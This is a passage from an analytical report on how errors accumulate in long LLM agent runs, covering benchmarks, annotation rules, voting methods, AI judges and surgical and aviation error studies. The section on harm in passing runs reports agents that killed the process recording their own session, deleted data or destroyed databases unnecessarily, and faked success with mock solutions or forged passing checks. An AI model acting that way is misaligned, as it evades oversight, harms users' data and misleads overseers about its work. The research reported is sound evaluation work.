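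On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew longer, and Claude's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. These drops are too large to be explained only by there being more parts that could fail. A model that succeeds at a short task 93% of the time should complete five independent ones in a row 68% of the time, and the test never joined more than five. Joining the tasks must have made each part harder, perhaps because the arms had to work around objects they had already moved.

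The models also could not repair mistakes in these robot tasks, because they wrote the whole plan before the simulator carried it out and got no feedback when a cube fell. The percentages are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that each comes from only 27 runs.

Part of the decline on web and operating-system tasks may come from how Wang, Bai and colleagues chose their starting tasks. They kept tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a first run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and a model that solves a task 60% of the time will often fail a second run even if the task stays the same length.

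The levels also aren't comparable between fields, because one level adds one or two permission checks in the operating system, two or three filters in a database, or a whole errand on the web. HORIZON guarantees that each added step is necessary, but not that it is as hard as the earlier ones.

Models newer than those of 2025 also do worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that produce 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 events was about a fifth of its score with a few events. Its score fell least in the Codex harness. More events also create more ways for the parts of a scene to interfere with one another, so these tasks have the same problem as the robot tasks.

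### Seven reasons for failing

HORIZON also sorts failed runs into seven categories. The examples here come from the operating-system and database tasks that Wang, Bai and colleagues use to illustrate the categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | Someone renames the columns of a database, and the agent keeps using the old names |
| Instruction | The agent must change permissions on all files except the user's own, but changes them all |
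| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table records when each entry was created |
| Planning error | The agent deletes the backup before it has finished moving the data |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The rule against touching the payments tables is still in the record, but the agent proposes a change to them |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted entries, and every later figure uses it |
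| Memory limitation | The database has hundreds of tables, and the agent retains only some of their descriptions |

The invoice agent's credit note would belong under history error accumulation, because the later steps all relied on the wrong entry. But one could also call the wrong entry itself a false assumption. Wang, Bai and colleagues accept that one run can fit several categories, but according to their project page, the language model judging the runs must choose a single primary category for each. The counts therefore can't show how often several problems occurred together.

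Planning errors were the most common category. Two experts who labelled 40 failed runs had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge and one expert scored 0.84, higher than the two experts did with each other, so the judge has probably learned that expert's way of interpreting the runs.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. Their main chart combines runs of all lengths within each field, so it is better evidence that these failures are common than that their share grows with task length.

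### The first illegal move

The best-known dispute about accumulating errors concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may not place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models and used a simulator to check every move. A model could make a wasteful move and undo it later, but one illegal move failed the whole answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. With ten disks, it often made its first illegal move around move 100, and it scored zero. Giving the models the solution method hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models suffer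 a "complete accuracy collapse" when problems become complex enough.

A constant slip rate per move can produce a similar pattern. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy on each of its 255 moves. At the same accuracy, it would solve five disks 81% of the time and nine disks 3% of the time. On average, that is less than one nine-disk success in the 25 attempts that Shojaee and colleagues made at each size, and they found that R1 collapsed at nine disks. The drop looks sudden partly because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

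*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a cleaner test, which keeps the number of disks at ten and asks only for the first c moves, so that c alone sets the length. The disks' labels are shuffled so that memorised solutions don't help. Accuracy again collapsed as c grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. One of Apple's results fits this model less well, because Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. A constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same move in both.

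*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. One objection was that the models ran out of space, since at ten tokens per move a 64,000-token answer has room for 12 disks but not 13. Some models had also stopped early with a remark that the list was getting too long. But in a corrected version, Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit, and argues that they chose to stop.

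Space limits explain little of the collapse, since they might make a model stop early but would not explain an illegal move at move 100. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that models failed without using up a 30,000-token allowance. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled at around eight disks.

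Lawsen was right about another puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river by boat. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple's test counted every answer to those cases as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those cases and pointed out that the models had already begun to fail at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, but reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four, even though that solution is longer.

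Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the full list of 32,767 moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give firm rates. Shojaee and colleagues object that the standard program probably appears in the training data, so reproducing it is weak evidence of whether a model can reason through the steps.

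Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a row, score zero on a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle and write a working program for a 15-disk one. Someone who only wants the disks moved would judge it by the program. Asking for the full list of moves is a better test of whether a model can carry out a thousand dependent steps without a tool, but the result can't support a general conclusion about reasoning. It is also weak evidence about work in which an agent can see that a step has failed and try again.

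### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. Their system, MAKER, calls the model afresh for every move. Each call contains the method, the disk positions and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting positions. Because the model never sees a long record, its error rate stayed about the same however many disks there were.

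For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table shows what this means when one answer in a thousand is wrong.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
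|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, and every move was right. MAKER must have collected more than three million answers, and at that error rate a few thousand of them were wrong. Counting moves instead of answers gives no slips, because the vote removed each wrong answer before it could affect the next move.

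Voting is affordable only if each call handles very little work. With c as the price of one step's answer, s as the number of steps and m as the number of steps per call, the expected cost is about

c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

With one step per call, the required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so a task ten times as long costs slightly more than ten times as much. The cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, m, because two answers count as the same vote only if they match at every step. At 99% accuracy per step and with the same k, calls of 100 steps cost 2.7 times as much in total as calls of one step, and calls of 1,000 steps cost about 23,000 times as much.

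The formula assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. That rules out a large overlap between errors, but not a small one. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared errors, MAKER discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

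More votes can't remove an error that all the voters share. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that, when errors are correlated, even an unlimited number of voters leaves some chance of a wrong decision. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained so little from majority voting in the running-sum task, where every voter read the same record with the same earlier mistakes. Voting also wouldn't help the invoice agent if the credit note's wording misled every copy of the model.

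Each step also has to pass on everything that later steps need. In the Tower of Hanoi, the next call needs only the positions of the disks and the previous move. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that over a million steps, the loss at each handover must be about one in a million or less, however good the voting is. A summary of a half-finished report is very unlikely to meet that standard.

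Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution, not what they call insight, because they supplied both the method and the division into steps. In early experiments, other copies of the model divided up large multiplications themselves, with promising results. In open-ended work, several next steps may be equally good, so votes could split between correct answers, and it may not be clear until much later which step was right.

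Checking every step has a similar limit. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent that builds computer simulations one step at a time and verifies each step before moving on. The checks caught some faults before later steps built on them but missed others. In one case, two operations were each sound alone but conflicted when combined, so no check of a single step could have found the conflict.

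## Labelled records of where runs go wrong

In the running-sum experiment, a program can check every total, so researchers know where each slip happened. An agent repairing real software leaves only a long log and a pass or fail result, so somebody has to read the log to find the slips. Several teams have done this for thousands of runs. Their labels are the closest we have to a direct count of wrong steps in realistic work, but each team used its own rule for what to mark.

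Rahman and colleagues, whose three conditions for a wrong step came up in the invoice example, published one of the largest of these records in September 2026. They analysed 2,518 runs: 1,851 from TerminalBench, 565 from several versions of SWE-bench, and 102 from BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. They released 1,423 labelled runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

### What the annotators marked

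Two annotators separately searched each run for its first mistake. A third settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unclear. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the two annotators scored 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. For software and computer-use runs, the team also checked a label for every step, starting from the labels in two earlier datasets, one of them *CodeTracer* (2026). The biology runs have a label only for the first mistake, so figures about sequences of steps exclude them.

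A run with a mistake isn't necessarily a failed run. Two of the four groups below follow from the others by subtraction.

| | Marked mistake | No marked mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 343 | 808 | 1,151 |
| Failed | 779 | 588 | 1,367 |
| Total | 1,122 | 1,396 | 2,518 |

Rahman and colleagues' rates for what happens "after the first mistake" cover all 1,122 runs in the first column. They write in one caption that these analyses describe only failed runs, but this can't be right, because 30.5% of the runs recovered and they define recovery as passing the task.

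### Looser and stricter rules

The third condition requires a wrong step to send the task away from any path that could still solve it. If the annotators had applied this strictly, no run could have passed after such a step, but 343 did. They evidently marked steps that led off course, whether or not the agent could recover.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, use a looser rule that counts any problematic step as an error, even if the agent soon fixes it. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, label each step as correct, neutral or wrong. The neutral label is for reasonable exploration that makes no progress, such as opening a valid link to a page that no longer exists. Every later step that depends on a mistake also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake.

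Rahman and colleagues used a second, stricter rule when they asked language models to find the mistakes. They told the models to look for a step that "directly contributes to a wrong outcome" or prevents a correct solution. The table applies the four rules to the invoice run as closely as their wording allows.

| Rule | Wrong steps | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, for judges | 8 | 1 |
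| Rahman and colleagues, for annotators | 5, 8 | 2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3, 5, 8 | 3 |
| Fan and colleagues | 5, 8, 9, 10, 12 | 5 |

The choice of rule also makes a large difference in real data. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs on Terminal-Bench, while Rahman and colleagues found a mistake in 23% of the computer-use runs that passed. Both groups used Terminal-Bench tasks, and their models and harnesses largely overlap. They probably read many of the same logs, because *CodeTracer* supplied 71.4% of Zhao and colleagues' runs and also supplied runs to Rahman and colleagues. The looser rule is the most likely reason for the gap, although Zhao and colleagues also kept only 89 tasks.

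A looser rule for what counts as an error makes agents look worse at avoiding errors and better at repairing them, because it adds many small errors that rarely cause a run to fail. Two papers can therefore report very different slip rates and recovery rates for the same agent, even if they agree on what it did.

### Original and inherited mistakes

Rahman and colleagues had a language model sort 6,967 wrong steps from the software and computer-use runs, using a list of 88 types, ten of which never occurred. A second model repeated the sorting. The two sets of labels agreed moderately well on broad families of mistakes (kappa 0.66) but poorly on the exact type (0.30), so only the broad results are reliable.

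Action mistakes, such as invalid commands or repeating a step that has already failed, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning mistakes made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. The models also judged whether each mistake was original or followed from an earlier one. About 45% were original when the family figures are combined. That share fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, so most of the wrong steps counted late in a run are consequences of earlier ones.

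The step labels show this bunching without any help from a model.

| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step is wrong after a right step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Ratio | 13.7 | 10.9 |

These figures resemble the earlier invented example of bunched slips, and they have the effect predicted there. About 10.9% of computer-use steps were wrong, and the runs averaged 31 steps. If slips were independent and every run had the average length, about 3% of runs would have had none, but 55% had none. Uneven run lengths explain part of the gap, but an estimate based on the average slip rate would still put the share of clean runs far too low.

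The ratios don't show that one mistake makes the next 11 to 14 times likelier, although Rahman and colleagues describe them this way. The totals suggest that the rates cover all runs, including the many with no mistakes. Those runs add thousands of right steps followed by right steps, which lowers the rate of mistakes after a right step (the first row of the table). If runs with and without mistakes are about equally long, leaving out the clean runs raises that rate to roughly 7% for software and 14% for computer use, and the ratios fall to about 6 and 4. This overcorrects, because it keeps only runs already known to contain a mistake. But it shows that much of the apparent effect may come from differences between runs, such as harder tasks or weaker agents.

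### After the first mistake

Overall, 30.5% of runs with a marked mistake still passed. In software, one of the two main fields, agents passed 72% of the time after a first mistake, compared with 19% in computer use, the other. The overall rate is low mainly because the corpus has about three computer-use runs with a mistake for every software run with one.

Pass rates after a mistake should be compared with pass rates in runs where the annotators marked no mistake. From the published counts, roughly three quarters of the software runs with no marked mistake passed, barely more than the 72% that passed after a mistake. In computer use, about half of the runs with no marked mistake passed, compared with 19% after a mistake. A first mistake is therefore a strong predictor of how a computer-use run will end but a very weak one for a software run.

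Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test exposes a mistake that a software agent's own reasoning missed. In their data, software agents overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases and usually passed anyway. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake but couldn't confirm that they had fixed it. Those that noticed passed only slightly more often than those that didn't (18% against 16%), and noticing made no difference to how often software agents passed. Pooling the two fields makes noticing look harmful, because computer-use agents notice their mistakes more often but rarely recover.

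The paper describes a "failure signature" with three parts. After the first mistake, 69.5% of runs never recover. The agent never notices the mistake in 38.5% of runs and carries on regardless in 72.6%. All three happen together in 13.7% of runs, less than the roughly 19% we would expect if they were unrelated (0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726), so they don't form a single pattern. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and noticing directional.

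They also report that 84% of failed runs end on a step that looks correct, and conclude that failure is usually silent. The rates are 70.7% for software and 87.6% for computer use, which average to 84% only if there is about one software run for every three computer-use runs. That is the ratio among runs with a marked mistake, but among failed runs it is closer to one in eight. The 84% figure therefore appears to describe runs with a marked mistake, including some that passed.

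A final step that looks correct is also not very surprising, because about nine in ten of all the labelled steps are correct. The labels judge each step by the evidence the agent had at the time, so an annotator could reasonably mark the invoice agent's last action as correct, since it emailed a report that matched its worksheet. Checking only the last step would miss most failures, but so would checking almost any other single step.

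### Harm in runs that passed

Rahman and colleagues also searched every run for unsafe actions, including runs that passed. In one run that passed, the agent killed the process that was recording its own session. A keyword scan flagged candidates, and a language model read the whole run to judge each one. The main judge found 65 unsafe actions, all unnecessary for the task. In 97% of them the agent showed no sign of having considered the risk, and 75% were irreversible. The most common were overwritten files (19), deleted data (17) and destroyed databases (13).

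Of the roughly 1,150 runs that passed, between 3 and 14 (0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on the judge. This rate is low, but an agent that deleted something irreplaceable in one of every hundred successful runs would be hard to trust with a company's files.

More than half of the unsafe actions (54%) were in steps that the annotators had labelled correct. This follows from the rule, because deleting someone's only copy of a file needn't take the agent further from solving the task. Counting wrong steps or failed tasks would miss this harm.

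The audit also found agents that faked success by writing mock solutions or forging a passing check, mostly in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check to catch them.

### One uncaught mistake or many?

Rahman and colleagues conclude that long tasks fail because agents rarely catch and reverse a single early mistake, not because they make more mistakes. If they are right, developers should focus more on detecting the first mistake than on lowering the general slip rate.

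Their own counts fit this only partly. The annotators marked no mistake in 588 of the 1,367 failed runs (43%), and finding the first mistake can't help where none was identified. Rahman and colleagues call these diffuse failures and describe them as building up gradually, but the label means only that no step met their three conditions. Reading or not reading something doesn't count as a mistake, so an agent can fail without one by never opening the right file. A repair that was reasonable on the evidence but fails a hidden test doesn't count either. Some of these runs may also have failed because of faulty tests, or contain a mistake that the annotators overlooked.

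The theory could at most account for the other 779 failures. These runs typically contain several wrong steps. Software runs with a mistake averaged about 3, and computer-use runs about 7.5. Computer-use runs also have the lower recovery rate, which we would expect if mistakes added up, but also if one uncaught mistake produced a string of others. Rahman and colleagues didn't compare the number of original mistakes on long and short tasks, which would test their claim more directly.

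Fan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from 1,000 shorter runs and 8,509 labelled steps. Across their four sets of tasks, 32% to 65% of steps were wrong in failed runs, compared with 4% to 14% in successful ones. They infer that runs fail because local mistakes accumulate. But they also count every step that depends on a mistake as wrong. A run could therefore have 60% wrong steps because of one early mistake that the agent never fixed, so we can't tell from these shares whether failed runs contain many separate mistakes or just one.

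Wang, Wen and colleagues provide better evidence against a single cause. They traced the faults in 95 failed runs and, in 26 of them, found a second, unrelated fault that also contributed to the failure. Correcting either fault alone would probably not have saved those runs. The labels suggest that one uncaught mistake is a common way for a long run to fail, though probably one of several. We can't tell from them how often correcting that mistake would have saved the run.

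### First mistake, decisive step and origin

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) marks a different step, the decisive error. Its dataset, Who&When, is built from 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents that were answering questions with tools such as web browsers. An error is decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step, the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps adjusted so that they are correct too. If several steps qualify, the earliest is the decisive one.

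Taken literally, this definition can count a harmless slip as the decisive one. In the invoice run, suppose we correct step 3, where the agent stripped the zeros from the telephone numbers, and then make all later steps correct. The run succeeds, but only because correcting the later steps also fixes the credit note. In practice, the annotators had to pick the most serious mistakes, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues admit can be subjective. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

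Wang, Wen and colleagues instead look for the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) marks the earliest step that introduces a decisive error left unrepaired at the end. These markers often fall on different steps.

| Marker | Step it points to | In the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake (Rahman and colleagues) | The earliest wrong step, repaired or not | 5 |
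| Decisive step (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) | The earliest step whose correction would have saved the run | 8 |
| Origin (Wang, Wen and colleagues) | The earliest fault that leads to the failure | 8, or earlier if the agent's plan was already wrong |
| Root cause (Zhang, Feng and colleagues) | The earliest unrepaired decisive error | 8 |

Suppose the invoice agent had written in its notes at step 2 that every document in the folder was a debt. The error would then originate at step 2, and step 8 would only follow the notes. But an annotator looking for the decisive step could well choose step 8, where the wrong figure entered the worksheet.

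Wang, Wen and colleagues compared their origin labels with the decisive-step labels for 88 of the Who&When runs. Both labels marked the same step in 40 runs. The origin came earlier in 37 runs, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. It came later in 11 runs, mostly because the agents had repaired the supposedly decisive mistake and a different one caused the failure.

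However, the annotator in this study was a language model, a separate copy of Anthropic's Claude that read each run and filled in a form with 38 fields. Wang, Wen and colleagues have no figure for agreement between people, and the model rated its confidence as high in only 38 of the 95 failed runs. They did check the 11 later origins by hand. The 37 earlier origins could show that people label too late, but a model asked for the earliest fault may also be more likely to blame a plan.

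In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. Either no agent mentioned the evidence, or one acknowledged it and continued unchanged.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also found, by text search and without annotators, that 26 of the 58 runs by one hand-built team of agents had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A record of agents' steps has no place for a failure caused by the surrounding software, and the Who&When labels attribute these failures to an individual agent. In 21 of the 25 runs, that agent isn't the one that crashed.

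All of these markers rest on someone's opinion about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) follows the Who&When method and doesn't require annotators to carry out the corrections they imagine. Annotators also see suggestions from three language models before they decide.

Suggestions like these may make annotators agree more than they would on their own. Fan and colleagues tested this by having separate annotators label 100 runs without the suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84% of steps, compared with 89% agreement between the original annotators, so the effect was probably small. But their runs were short, averaging between 3 and 16 steps in each group of runs.

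Agreement was much lower on long runs. LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps, and its annotators saw summaries of the agents' activity but no opinions about the cause. When two people labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38% of the pairs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had two experts settle the disagreements and removed cases that remained ambiguous. Even so, choosing a single turning point in a run of 150 steps seems partly a matter of interpretation.

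### Can a model find the mistake?

Reading runs by hand is slow, so researchers would like a language model to do it. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in each TRAVERSE run that contained one.

| Judge | Software: exact step | Software: within 3 steps | Computer use: exact step | Computer use: within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
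| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

Every judge found the exact step in fewer than a third of the runs. The best judge found it in 63% of the biology runs, but those average only about ten steps. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so current models may do better.

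Part of the low accuracy may come from the judges' instructions, which were stricter than the annotators' rule. In the invoice run, the correct answer under the annotators' rule is step 5, but a judge that followed its instructions would answer step 8 and be marked wrong.

Claude Opus 4.6 did worst on software mostly because it reported a mistake in only 32% of the software runs that had one. It chose the right step in about a quarter of those. GPT-5.5 reported a mistake in 82% of the software runs that had one, but it also reported mistakes in many correct runs.

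Judges seem better at telling whether a run went wrong at all, but even the best scores are only slightly higher than a judge would get by flagging every run. Rahman and colleagues use F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that had a mistake) with recall (the share of runs with a mistake that the judge flagged). The best F1 was 69.9% for software and 88.2% for computer use. Because 51% of the software runs and 75% of the computer-use runs in TRAVERSE contain a mistake, a judge that flagged every run would score 67.5% and 85.7%. Five of the six judges scored below 67.5% on software.

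Rahman and colleagues then trained their own judge, Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They had another model write an explanation for each correct label in 1,904 runs. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations, then practised on the same runs and received a reward when its labels matched the annotators'.

The design of the reward mattered because most steps are correct. Averaging the share of correct steps recognised and the share of wrong steps caught would give a model 0.5 for calling every step correct. Rahman and colleagues multiplied the two shares instead, so this strategy gets zero. They added a smaller reward for judging the whole run correctly, because otherwise a model early in training that caught no mistakes would get no signal to learn from.

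They report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges on runs it hadn't trained on. They also used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, the attempts Scout chose passed 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. Scout's lead over Gemini amounts to about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout reached 78.0%, only 0.6 points ahead of the next-best judge. Scout chose the attempt it rated most likely to be correct, which doesn't require finding the mistakes in the others, so these gains show that it is good at recognising successful runs, a useful skill but a different one from locating mistakes.

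Other studies find that accuracy drops on longer runs. Fan and colleagues' best judge labelled 81.6% of steps correctly and gave the right answer about the first wrong step in 65.8% of runs. These figures are much higher than those for TRAVERSE, but the runs were shorter, and a judge got credit for recognising that a run had no mistakes. In the original Who&When tests, the best method found the decisive step 14.2% of the time, and all methods scored close to zero on runs of more than about 90 steps.

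With a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods scored between 30% and 36% on Who&When but 3% to 13% on LongRCA Bench. Zhang, Feng and colleagues raised the best LongRCA Bench result to 24.1% with a method that first collects suspicious steps and then checks whether each agent was following a faulty instruction from another. Two people choose the same step only 40% of the time on these runs, so a judge's score of 24% is closer to human performance than it first appears.

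Finding a mistake while the agent is still working is harder, because the judge can't see how the run ends. Zhao and colleagues gave a model only the beginning of each run and asked whether the run could still succeed. The model was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but even when it was given the task's requirements, it flagged only 29% of the runs that could no longer succeed.

### Hard tasks produce both slips and failures

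Every rate in these records comes from observing agents, not from an experiment, so a link between mistakes and failure may have another cause. The obvious candidate is task difficulty, because a hard task makes an agent more likely to slip and also more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the slip.

Comparing the pass rates of runs with and without a marked mistake can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent makes a marked mistake in 20% of runs on easy tasks and 80% of runs on hard ones. It passes 90% of easy runs and 20% of hard runs whether or not it makes a mistake, so the mistakes do no harm. Yet only 34% of runs with a mistake pass, compared with 76% of the others, a wider gap than Rahman and colleagues found in computer use.

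Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, measured how strong this effect can be in real data. They tested programs that try to predict whether a run will fail, using AUROC, the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

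In one example, an agent tried two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that looks up these success rates and never reads the runs gets an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it gives every attempt the same rating. In one large collection of coding runs, such a predictor reached 0.945 overall, as good as the best published systems that read the runs.

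Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful runs only with failed runs of the same task by the same agent, and found that the early steps did little to predict the outcome. In 67,074 runs by one coding model, predictors scored between 0.49 and 0.50 even after 20 turns. In another collection of runs, by weaker models, the score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after 20. The researchers estimate that stopping unpromising runs early would save enough work to be worthwhile only if predictors reached a score of about 0.84 to 0.93.

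These predictors used surface features, such as message length and the number of error reports, so a careful reader might still learn something from the steps. But their failure does show that a comparison across tasks can't establish how much damage a mistake does. Rahman and colleagues compare runs of many different tasks by several models, so their finding that computer-use runs with a mistake pass less often could reflect the mistakes, the difficulty of the tasks, or both.

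Comparing repeated runs of one task would remove most of this problem. Researchers could also test directly whether a mistake caused a failure by restoring the run to the step just before the mistake, supplying the correct action, and letting the agent continue several times. *CodeTracer* comes closest to this test. It replayed failed runs with a diagnosis of the mistake added, and reports that some then succeeded within the same budget. This shows that the diagnosis helps, but to show that the marked step caused the failure, researchers would also have to correct other steps in the same run and find that this helped less.

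## Slips that are repaired and slips that cannot be

A label on the first wrong step doesn't show whether the agent later fixed the slip. To count unrepaired slips, someone has to follow each one to the end of the run and record what went wrong, whether anyone noticed, what repair followed, if any, how many steps the repair took and what damage remained. The table lists these details for the invoice run and for the deleted receipts in the other version of that run.

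| Slip | Noticed | Repair | Steps spent | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips zeros from telephone numbers (step 3) | No | None | 0 | Wrong numbers in a copy that nobody received |
| Matches payments by amount (step 5) | At step 6 | New matches at step 7 | 2 | Nothing |
| Enters the credit note as a debt (step 8) | No | None | 0 | A total that is €800 too high |
| Deletes the only copy of the receipts (step 11, other version) | No | Impossible | 0 | Missing receipts |

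Noticing and repairing need separate columns because either can happen without the other. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Intervene?* that agents gave no sign of noticing 172 of the 725 slips they repaired. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for a while and then choose the right product. The last column is the hardest to fill in because the log records only what the agent did and saw, so someone has to check the files and accounts after the run.

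### Operating theatres and cockpits

Researchers who study people at work were recording errors this way decades ago. De Leval (2000), in *Human factors and cardiac surgery*, examined 243 arterial switch operations by 21 surgeons. In this operation, the surgeon swaps a newborn's two main arteries, which are attached to the wrong sides of the heart. The operations took place at 16 UK hospitals over 18 months, according to Bhat (2016) in *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery*.

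A trained observer watched each operation and wrote a report. The researchers extracted major and minor events from these reports. A major event was a failure that could threaten the baby's life. A minor event was a failure they would not expect to have serious consequences on its own. The researchers also asked for self-assessments, but these were unhelpful.

Of the 243 babies, 6.6% died, and 24.3% of the operations ended in a death or a near miss. Major events were closely linked to death even after the researchers allowed for differences between the patients (p < 0.001). But if the team compensated appropriately for a major event, the risk of death fell sharply (p = 0.003). A count of major events alone would not show this, because it doesn't separate the crises that the team brought under control from those it didn't.

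The total number of minor events was also closely linked to deaths and near misses (p < 0.001). According to Bhat, teams usually don't notice minor events, so they don't try to compensate for them. A later analysis by the same group concluded that uncompensated minor events can make it harder for a team to deal with a major one. Counting only the slips that cause harm themselves could therefore miss some that lower the chance of repairing the next.

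Bhat also describes a study of 102 children's heart operations, in which teams compensated for 90% of major events and 90% of minor ones. With an average of 1.2 major and 15.3 minor events per operation, that leaves about one uncompensated major event for every eight operations and three uncompensated minor events for every two. (*Depicting adverse events in cardiac theatre* gives medians of 1.1 and 18.3 for the same study.)

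Aviation uses a similar approach called threat and error management. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, compare it to defensive driving, which teaches people how to keep a safety margin rather than how to change gear. Airlines collect data on this by auditing ordinary flights. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, start from the premise that crews make errors every day and that how they manage those errors matters more than whether they make them.

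According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an audit at IranAir defined an error as a crew action that leads to a deviation from what the crew or the airline intended or expected. Crews manage many of their errors. The rest lead to another error or to an undesired aircraft state, such as an incorrect configuration, and possibly to an accident. An undesired state is much like the contaminated state in the three-state model, because something is wrong but the crew can still save the flight.

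In a presentation on analysing the audits, Klinect separates prevalence from mismanagement. Prevalence is the percentage of flights with a threat, an error or an undesired state. Mismanagement is the percentage of these that lead to a crew error. At an airline with high prevalence and low mismanagement, crews slip often but cope well.

The two kinds of count can differ widely. Werfelman (2013) describes an assessment of the same type among aircraft maintenance workers in the UK. The researchers found errors in 86% of observations, most of them inconsequential. In 34% of observations, errors led to an undesired state, usually because nobody had checked some part of the aircraft for damage.

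### How often agents repair their own slips

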